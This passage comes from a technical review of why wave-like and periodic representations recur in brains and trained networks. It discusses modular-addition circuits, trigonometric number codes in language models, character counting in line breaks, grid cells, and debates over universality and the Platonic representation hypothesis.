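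The second network used the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies near the rim at 225 degrees. The midpoint between 9 and 6 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock. Other sums have lines at other angles, which divide the clock face like slices of a pizza.

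For one frequency $w$, the pizza algorithm scores an answer as

$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The pizza algorithm's advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which two units that set negative values to zero can compute together.

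To test this account, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles, accuracy was 91%, because each circle works for some of the differences where the others fail.

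The team then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy and had circular embeddings, so a researcher who looked only at the geometry of the embeddings would miss the difference in mechanism.

Among transformers with perfect accuracy on new pairs, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The embeddings of other networks lay along lines or more complicated curves. The criterion required the first four principal components to be almost perfect sinusoids, so some of the rejected networks may still have had partly periodic codes.

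*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. One-layer transformers typically use three to eight, while simple feedforward networks can use every available frequency. The paper still argues that these networks all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, clock and pizza are two ways of implementing that algorithm. Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do.

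### From addition to other operations

The choice of basis can hide a periodic code. Earlier researchers found nearly all frequencies in the embeddings of networks that had learned modular multiplication, and concluded that these networks must work differently from those that learn addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the spread of frequencies to the use of the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the embeddings contained only a few frequencies, and they found that the network did clock arithmetic on the exponents. Periodic codes also occur outside transformers that receive numbers as tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of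 Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to produce a picture of the sum combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

Clock arithmetic is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can follow one another and can all be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where the order of two shuffles matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to name the single operation that has the same effect as two given ones. They proposed that the networks represent each operation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiply the matrices, and score each answer by

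$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the product is the identity matrix, and no other operation gives a higher score. For modular addition the matrices are rotations by the angles $wa$ and $wb$, and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, as in Nanda's transformer.

Every group has a limited number of basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. The main network for card shuffles relied on two of the six useful ones. One only distinguishes odd shuffles from even ones, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 85% of the variance in the scores, and discarding the rest reduced the loss by 70%.

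Chughtai and colleagues extended the analysis to seven groups and two architectures, using several random seeds for each. They found the same general algorithm in every case, but the representations varied. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, most learned two representations and some learned more, but they did not all learn the same ones. Networks tended to learn simpler representations, though not always. The team concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which networks draw on a common family of features and circuits, but not in the strong form, in which they all learn the same ones.

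Even the common algorithm is in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argues that networks trained on card shuffles work with cosets, which are sets of related operations, rather than multiplying matrices. With five cards, for example, the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place form a coset. If one shuffle does this and the next moves the card in third place to fifth, the combined shuffle moves the first card to fifth place. This rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers, and a few similar facts leave only one.

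The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the four-row matrices also record where each card goes. If a unit tracks such a coset, its activity will look like part of this representation even if the network never multiplies two matrices. The share of variance that a representation explains therefore can't be used to decide between the accounts. Two teams with complete access to such small networks still described the algorithm differently, which is a reason for caution about mechanisms inferred from brain recordings.

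### Helices in language models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, where waves are also useful because the last digit of a decimal number is its remainder after division by 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model further trained on addition used slow waves for the approximate size of the answer and fast waves for remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate, so the fast waves came from the earlier training on text.

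Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three older language models with 6 to 8 billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. The models added numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 81%, 77% and 98%. The researchers approximated a model's activity for the number $a$ as

$$\mathbf{h}(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\mathsf T}$$

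with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's much larger space. One wave combined with the steadily growing term $a$ traces a helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix.

In this code, 27 has a phase of 252 degrees in the wave of period 10 and about 97 degrees in the wave of period 100. For 35, the phases are 180 and 126 degrees. Adding the phases within each wave gives 72 degrees in the first, which means a last digit of 2, and 223 degrees in the second, which means 62. The wave of period 100 would be enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart in it, compared with 36 degrees in the wave of period 10. All four periods divide 100, so the faster waves add precision rather than range, unlike grid modules whose periods share no factors.

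Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by changing the first number in a problem, then replacing the model's activity for that number with an approximation of its activity for the original number. If the approximation contains what the model needs, the score of the original answer should recover. The table shows this recovery in GPT-J at its best layer, for addition and five other tasks. The principal components use as many dimensions as the helix.

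| Task | Actual activity | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a / 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting all of the number's activity. But on three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the models probably also represent something else about numbers.

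In GPT-J, a few attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) bring the helices of both numbers to the last token of the problem. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for the answer. The researchers interpret this as the clock algorithm, but they did not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Pizza networks also start from circles, so the helix alone does not show how the model adds. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models, attribute the models' arithmetic to rules of thumb carried out by particular neurons.

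### Similar spectra with different codes

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared language models from different families. In representational similarity analysis, number embeddings were more similar across models than embeddings of random pieces of words, and they shared the same dominant frequencies. This is good evidence that the number embeddings have similar geometry, but the models also learned from similar text, in which people write numbers in base 10.

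In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of agreement that earlier work had tended to merge. The first is a peak in the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings. Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and word embeddings from the 2010s. The same peaks appeared in the spectrum of each number's frequency in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

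A peak in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read a number's remainder after division by the peak's period. Suppose a single unit represents the numbers 0 to 7, with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the even numbers and 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for the odd ones. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. If each value is instead the number itself, no threshold separates them. The wave of period 2 is equally strong in both cases, because the odd numbers' values are on average 1 higher than the even numbers'.

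The next table gives the classifier's score for remainders after division by 10, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The team trained all the systems on the same 10 billion tokens of text, except for the changes listed. All the systems had the peaks.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 78 |
| Word2vec, an older method for word embeddings | 29 |
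| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 |
| Transformer, at most one number per training sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers redrawn at random with the same frequencies | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer but no readable remainders. It learned the remainders when given residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The last three rows show that readable remainders depend on the words and other numbers around each number, while the peaks need only how often each number appears. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against inferring modular structure from a spectrum, and name Nanda's study as an example. The warning applies less to that study, because Nanda's team also removed the waves and measured how much worse the network performed.

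Fu's team also trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the model read in groups of three, the embeddings had clear peaks and remainders could be read from them almost perfectly. Each group of digits in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so this task includes modular addition. When every number fitted into a single token, the code varied with the random seed and the training method, and remainders could not be read from it. In base 15, the networks learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. The periods in language models thus reflect how people write numbers, and their recurrence across models is not evidence that 2, 5 and 10 are special for learning systems in general.

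### Counting characters in a line

Language models also represent quantities that the text never states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. If lines can hold 40 characters and the current one has 35, the word "elephant" has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the token lengths and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

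As the count grows, the model's population state moves along a smooth curve, which Gurnee and colleagues call a manifold. The curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions of a much larger space. The researchers also describe the activity as a combination of sparse features, much as sparse coding describes an image. Each counting feature is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen at higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells. They compare others, which become active as the end of the line approaches, to boundary cells, which fire near the walls of a room. The comparison covers only tuning curves, and they did not test it against recordings.

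This code is wave-like in a weaker sense than the helix. Its principal components resemble waves, but each feature has a single peak, as in the simulated motor neurons with different delays. A straight line would need only one dimension but would leave neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, while a separate dimension for every count would require more than a hundred. The curve is a compromise between the two and bends back on itself in ripples.

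Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. In one head, for example, a count of 35 might line up with a width of 40, so the head responds most strongly when about five characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. In a plane with these two axes, a straight line separates words that fit from words that don't, so a weighted sum is enough to tell them apart.

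To test whether the model uses the curve, the team replaced the part of the activity that carries the count with the average activity for a different count. The predicted line breaks changed accordingly. The team also found character sequences that act like visual illusions. One is "@@", which marks changed sections in some computer code. When it was inserted into ordinary text, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

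Later studies looked for the same code in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features with hill-shaped tuning curves for position in the line, and reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis in models including Llama 3.1-8B, and its results did not fully match Anthropic's.

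## Why the same functions recur

At least four things can produce wave-like codes in a brain or a trained network. If correlations in the data depend only on the distance between two points, the principal components are sinusoidal. The task may require a code that a given shift changes in the same way from any starting point. Limits on activity or weights can favour one wave-like code over others that carry the same information. The people who build a network can also supply the pattern through its architecture or training targets. Most of the five cases involve more than one of these causes.

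### Sinusoids from shift-invariant correlations

Suppose a signal has values at $N$ evenly spaced points around a ring, and the covariance between two points $d$ places apart is $c(d)$ wherever the pair lies. Direction makes no difference, so $c(-d) = c(d)$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the patterns that the matrix only rescales.

A cosine that completes a whole number $k$ of cycles around the ring is such a pattern. With $w = 2\pi k/N$, the matrix turns its value at point $j$ into

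$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\big(w(j-d)\big) = \cos(wj)\sum_d c(d)\cos(wd) + \sin(wj)\sum_d c(d)\sin(wd)$$

The last sum is zero, because the terms for $d$ and $-d$ cancel. This leaves the original cosine times $\sum_d c(d)\cos(wd)$, a multiplier that is the same at every point. A sine gives the same multiplier. The cosines and sines for all values of $k$ form $N$ patterns at right angles to one another, so they are a complete set of principal components, and each multiplier is the variance of its component.

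On a ring of four points, let each point have variance 1, each pair of neighbours covariance 0.5 and each pair of opposite points covariance 0.2.

| Pattern | After multiplication by the matrix | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), constant | (2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0), one cycle, cosine | (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1), one cycle, sine | (0, 0.8, 0, −0.8) | 0.8 |
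| (1, −1, 1, −1), two cycles | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |

The cosine and sine have equal variance, so any mixture of them, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), is an equally good component. The correlations therefore determine the frequencies of the waves but not their phases.

The proof doesn't depend on learning, brains or what the signal represents, so any method close to principal component analysis will find waves in data of this kind, including photographs and simulated motor neurons that differ only in their delays. The components are only approximately sinusoidal on a line or in an image patch, because these have edges.

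### Months on a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to words. Older word embeddings such as word2vec learn only from how often two words appear near each other compared with what chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these embeddings are the strongest eigenvectors of the table of these comparisons. Karkada's team found that the table's entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so the months behave like points on a ring and their embeddings form a circle.

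Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. In that case, the amplitude of the wave with frequency $k_n$ is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fall. The slowest waves are the strongest, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle, and the weaker, faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Historical years lie on a line, and their embeddings follow an open, rippled curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map. The team found similar shapes in word embeddings, text-embedding models and large language models.

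A weighted sum of these waves can approximate the year, as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and adding more waves makes the approximation more precise. A linear probe can therefore read dates or coordinates from a language model even if the model doesn't store them along straight lines.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words in Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (the team left out May, which has other meanings). They attribute this to the many words whose use depends on the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". The combined effect of these words outweighs the 144 deleted entries. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

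A pattern can survive the loss of its most obvious source, which makes the effect of a deletion harder to interpret. In a study of number embeddings, Fu's team intervened more thoroughly by redrawing every number in the training text at random. After that, the numbers' remainders could no longer be read from the embeddings.

The proof covers word embeddings, and the agreement with large language models is an empirical finding. Those models also use context. When a prompt made it clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. The team suggests that predicting an animal's next position would produce grid-like waves in the same way. Such prediction could explain why the waves appear, but not why they form hexagonal patterns that are shifted copies of one another.

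### Codes that follow a shift and codes that ignore it

Waves can suit a task even when its inputs are uncorrelated. In modular addition, each number is a separate token with no built-in relation to its neighbours, but the answers follow a regular pattern, because adding 1 to either number always moves the answer by 1.

Path integration similarly requires that a given step change the population state by the same rule from every starting position. Two steps in a row must also have the same effect as the single step that combines them. Rotations meet these requirements because their angles add. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) proves that if a step $\mathbf{d}$ rotates the activity of a pair of neurons by the angle $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, then after a walk from the state (1, 0) with net displacement $\mathbf{D}$, their activities are $\cos(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{D})$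 and $\sin(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{D})$, whatever the route. Scaling activity up or down at each step would also combine correctly, but activity would grow without limit in one direction and shrink toward zero in the other.

Other tasks require the output to stay the same when the input shifts, such as detecting a pattern wherever it occurs. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, the weights of a network with this invariance must be waves.

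For a single unit on a ring, the argument takes a few steps. The unit has a complex weight $W(j)$ for each point $j$ and computes its output from the weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting the input by one place has the same effect as shifting the weights one place the other way. If the output never changes, the shifted weights must compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem assumes that two sets of weights of equal overall size can do this only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number $u$ of size 1. Therefore

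$$W(j+1) = u\,W(j), \qquad W(j) = W(0)\,u^{\,j}, \qquad u^N = 1$$

The phase of the complex weights changes by the same angle from each point to the next and completes a whole number of turns around the ring. The real and imaginary parts of the weights are therefore a cosine and a sine of position on the ring.

On the four-point ring, the weights 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$ satisfy this rule. A unit that outputs the squared magnitude of the weighted sum computes $(x_0-x_2)^2+(x_1-x_3)^2$. The signal (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the shifted signal (0, 3, 1, 0) gives 1 + 9 = 10. A unit that outputs only $x_0^2$ would give 9 and then 0. The energy model of complex cells also squares and adds the outputs of two wave-like filters a quarter of a cycle apart.

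The theorem extends to other symmetries, with irreducible representations in place of waves. If the weights of different units are also at right angles and complete, the network contains the whole Fourier transform for that symmetry. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of signals related by a hidden transformation, with a penalty that encouraged such weights. They recovered the rules for combining the transformations from the weights for three groups, including the symmetries of a triangle. The recovery usually still worked when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5.

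The theorem describes a network that is already invariant and does not show that training makes a network invariant. It also requires complex weights, which few networks have. For deep networks, it covers only the first layer and needs further assumptions, and Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether it extends to attention. The waves in the theorem fill the whole ring, so it does not account for Gabor functions. It also does not apply directly to grid cells, which the paper mentions as motivation, because a code for position has to change when the animal moves.

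### Grid modules as modular arithmetic

Grid cells and transformers that learn modular addition both use waves, but the stronger link is that both perform modular addition. Each grid module adds the animal's movement to its phase, modulo its period.

Burak, Brookings and Fiete proposed this interpretation in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, soon after the discovery of grid cells. Dividing 999,999 by periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, for example, leaves remainders of 0, 9, 15, 8 and 10. Adding 1 changes these to 1, 10, 0, 9 and 11. The third remainder returns to zero without affecting the others, whereas in decimal notation the same sum carries a 1 through every digit. In the recordings that Burak and colleagues discuss, the phase of one lattice likewise does not jump when a finer lattice completes a cycle.

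The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also adds phases, but it uses several waves for the same modulus, which makes the correct answer stand out more clearly from the wrong ones. Grid modules have different periods, which can extend the range of positions they distinguish. The transformer also has to combine two stored numbers, which the clock algorithm does by multiplying cosines and sines. In the attractor model, the animal's velocity shifts a bump of activity instead.

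Burak and colleagues reject the idea that grid cells compute a Fourier transform of the animal's surroundings. Adding waves to form a single bump at the animal's location would require periods as long as the whole range, but they estimated the longest lattice period at under 2 metres. In their simulations, 12 modules with periods of 30 to 74 cm could distinguish positions 6 cm apart over an area of about 2 by 2 km. Later recordings suggest that rats have fewer than ten modules, so the actual capacity is probably much smaller.

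*A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) instead treats the modules as a hierarchy whose range equals the largest period. Each coarse module narrows down which firing field of the next finer module the animal is in. In this model, the fewest neurons are needed when the ratio between successive spacings is $\sqrt{e}$, or about 1.65, for ideal neurons and 1.4 to 1.7 for realistic ones. The measured average of 1.42 is just within the realistic range. On this view, each module still performs modular addition, but the brain doesn't combine remainders to cover large distances.

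Destroying individual modules could help decide between the two accounts. In Burak's scheme, losing enough modules would impair the estimate of position at every scale, whereas in a hierarchy, losing the finest module should only make the estimate less precise.

### Limits that choose between equivalent codes

Symmetry determines which waves a code contains, but not how single units combine them. Let $\mathbf{g}(x)$ be a population code and $Q$ a rotation of the population space. The code $Q\mathbf{g}(x)$ has the same distances between states and the same total squared activity. If a matrix $W$ updates the original code after a step, $QWQ^{\mathsf T}$ updates the rotated one, and rotating a linear readout's weights by $Q$ keeps its output the same. An objective that depends only on these properties therefore has the same value for both codes. For this reason, researchers see waves in the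 principal components of word embeddings but have no reason to expect them in any single dimension.

A limit on individual units makes some codes better than others that would otherwise be equally good. The table compares two units that represent an angle $\theta$, before and after a 45-degree rotation of the population space.

| | Separate waves | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | $\cos\theta$ | $(\cos 2\theta+\cos\theta)/\sqrt{2}$ |
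| Second unit | $\cos 2\theta$ | $(\cos 2\theta-\cos\theta)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Average squared activity, both units | 1 | 1 |
| Average absolute activity, both units | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Constant each unit needs to stay non-negative | 1 | 0.80 |

The rotated code is better on the last two measures. Its units have their highest peaks at 0 and 180 degrees, and their tuning curves are shifted copies of each other. A sparsity penalty or a ban on negative activity can therefore turn plain waves into localised or repeating peaks.

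Whether sparsity favors particular units also depends on the data. If photographs were Gaussian noise with the same correlations, their components, once scaled to equal variance, would have the same statistics after any rotation, so no choice of units would be sparser than another. Real photographs contain edges, which make some choices sparser than others.

Non-negativity alone does not make hexagonal grids optimal. In a simplified version of the problem analysed by Dorrell and colleagues, all lattices were equally good, however fine, and hexagons became the best choice only when other terms favoured a limited band of frequencies. Gao's group obtained hexagonal grids in 2021 without requiring non-negativity, an exception that remains unexplained. Their model did require steps of equal length to change the population state by the same amount, whatever their direction, which also favours hexagons.

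### Removing one ingredient at a time

A pattern that looks learned can come from a network's architecture or training targets. For example, the audio front end LEAF starts with Gabor filters, and the place-cell targets supply the pattern in Sorscher's grid networks. Dorrell and Whittington point out that in several networks with multiple grid modules, the designers had divided the units into modules beforehand.

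The best way to find out what a constraint contributes is to remove it and train again. The table lists such results for each case. They come from networks and mathematical models because nobody can rerun a brain's evolution or development without one of its constraints.

| Case | Mathematical form | Symmetry | Limit that fixes the form | Effect of removing an ingredient | Level of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
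| Vision | Gabor function or Gaussian derivative | Shifts of the image | Sparse activity, or small filter windows | Without a sparsity penalty, waves fill the patch | Tuning curves |
| Hearing | Gammatone function | Shifts in time | Independent or sparse outputs; mechanics in the ear | Without brief sounds in training, filters are no longer localised in time | Tuning curves |
| Navigation | Sum of three waves 60 degrees apart | Shifts across the floor | Non-negative activity and a preferred wavelength | Without non-negativity, square lattices; without path integration, unaligned ones | Tuning curves; different mechanism in standard networks |
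| Fast reaches | Rotation that fades after about one cycle | None established | Penalties on weights, firing rates and complicated dynamics | Without penalties, rotations fit less well; without recurrent connections, they weaken | Population activity; brain mechanism unknown |
| Modular addition | Phases in a few waves | Shifts modulo $P$ | Small weights | Without regularisation, no generalisation to new pairs | No known counterpart of this wave code in brains |

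Without the limit, the waves still appear in vision and navigation, but in vision they spread over the whole patch, and in navigation they combine into squares instead of hexagons. This is what one would expect if the waves come from symmetry and the limit determines how units combine them. The hearing experiment changed the training data rather than a limit, so it shows that the filters depend on the sounds, but not that a sparsity penalty alone would produce the ear's filters.

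### Why the motor cortex fits poorly

The rotations in the motor cortex share some mathematics with the other waves. If a population follows a fixed linear rule, its activity consists of terms of the form $e^{\lambda t}$, where the real part of $\lambda$ sets how fast a term grows or fades and the imaginary part sets its frequency. The rule is the same at every moment, so it is symmetric under shifts in time.

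This symmetry is a property of the circuit, and reaching does not require it. The state of the motor cortex rotates over time, in the same direction for every reach, whereas in a Fourier-like code for direction the phase would track the target's direction. No known symmetry of reaching determines the rotation frequencies either. Rotation is also less distinctive than a hexagonal lattice, because most large recurrent circuits with unequal connections in the two directions have some rotating components. Neurons that fire in sequence can also produce rotation without any dynamical rule.

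Keller, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Spatiotemporal Perspective on Dynamical Computation in Neural Information Processing Systems* that a recurrent network can process a moving input in the same way as a stationary one only if its internal state moves in step with the input. They connect this symmetry, which might apply to movement, with travelling waves in many parts of the brain, including the motor and premotor cortex of macaques. In one experiment they cite, electrical stimulation against the direction of these waves delayed the animals' reactions.

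That result suggests the waves help start a movement, but it doesn't show that they track a moving input. During a reach, the obvious moving input is the arm, so the proposal suits a feedback loop better than a ballistic movement prepared in advance. Pedalling is more likely than reaching to have the symmetry of a ring, because every turn repeats the last. Activity in the supplementary motor area fits this distinction, since it rotated when monkeys turned a pedal but not when they reached. Motor cortex activity doesn't fit it, because it also rotates during single reaches.

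## Whether shared motifs show a universal representation

The recurrence of wave-like codes could support a broad claim about learning. The argument has three premises:

1. Brains and trained networks contain the same structure.
2. The structure arose independently in the two.
3. Nobody designed the networks to show it, or selected them because they did.

The conclusion is that the structure is a solution that any capable learner would reach.

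The first premise holds best for vision and hearing, where brains and networks have similar filters. It holds only partly for navigation and reaching, where the mechanisms differ or are unknown. The transformers' Fourier-like code for numbers has no known counterpart in brains.

The examples also differ in how independent they are of brains and of one another. AlexNet learned its filters without brain recordings, although convolutional networks descend from Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex. Smith and Lewicki's code was learned from sound alone, while Sussillo's motor networks received inputs derived from monkeys' neurons, and many grid networks were trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. Language models are not independent of one another, since they learn from similar text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues,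 2026) counts shared representations among the signs that such a theory is emerging, and also notes that universal phenomena have become more common as developers have converged on the same best practices.

The premise that these codes were not designed into the networks is false for Sorscher's grid networks, whose training targets set the wavelength, and for audio networks that start with Gabor filters. It is doubtful for vision networks, because researchers tend to suspect a bug if the first layer looks unusual, and for motor networks, because researchers deliberately chose the penalties that made them brain-like. It holds best for modular addition, where nobody expected networks to learn waves.

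Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion that shared motifs show a universal representation would be too strong. Learners with the same data, task and limits may reach one solution while other, equally capable learners reach another. Most of Schaeffer's networks tracked position without grid cells, and mouse V1 works with many receptive fields that no Gabor function describes.

### The universality claim and the Platonic hypothesis

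In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This idea, which they called universality, was one of their three claims about how to study networks. They described it as speculative and had only a few examples, such as curve detectors in several image classifiers. If it were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features; otherwise, they would have to study every important model separately. He and colleagues list universality among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks by their internal circuits.

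*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality behind them.

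Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough training, the inner product of the population states for observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\mathbf{f}(a)\cdot\mathbf{f}(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If chance would put them together in 1% of cases and they actually occur together in 4%, the logarithm is 1.39. The same comparison with chance underlies the word embeddings in which the months form a circle. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one caption, images would occur together exactly as often as their captions. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same inner products.

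This argument, where it holds, concerns population geometry, which does not determine the tuning curves of individual units. The Platonic hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect Gabor-like units or hexagonal maps, and finding them does little to support it.

Real captions also leave out much of what an image contains. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. They suggest that the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the models can agree. They also say that robotics shows no comparable convergence, and that some of the agreement may come from researchers' preference for human-like systems.

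To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's space, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in the language model's space. The score is the average share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs that later studies took from this benchmark. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

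### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even when nothing else changes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to width and depth. Suppose two unrelated networks with $d_1$ and $d_2$ uncorrelated units, each of variance 1, respond to $n$ inputs. The squared covariances between their units add up, on average, to

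$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{n-1}$$

so wider networks appear to share more by chance. Deeper networks benefit because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers give more opportunities for a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the entire search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the level that only 5% of shuffled results exceed. If that level is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

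Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the score based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

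*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the neighbour score never tested distances, although Huh's idealised theory implies that distances should agree. The original measurement therefore tested a weaker claim than the theory makes.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances. This measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the samples in each model, then counts how many links two models share. The resulting score also rose with the models' ability, and it closely followed the neighbour score across the 204 pairs.

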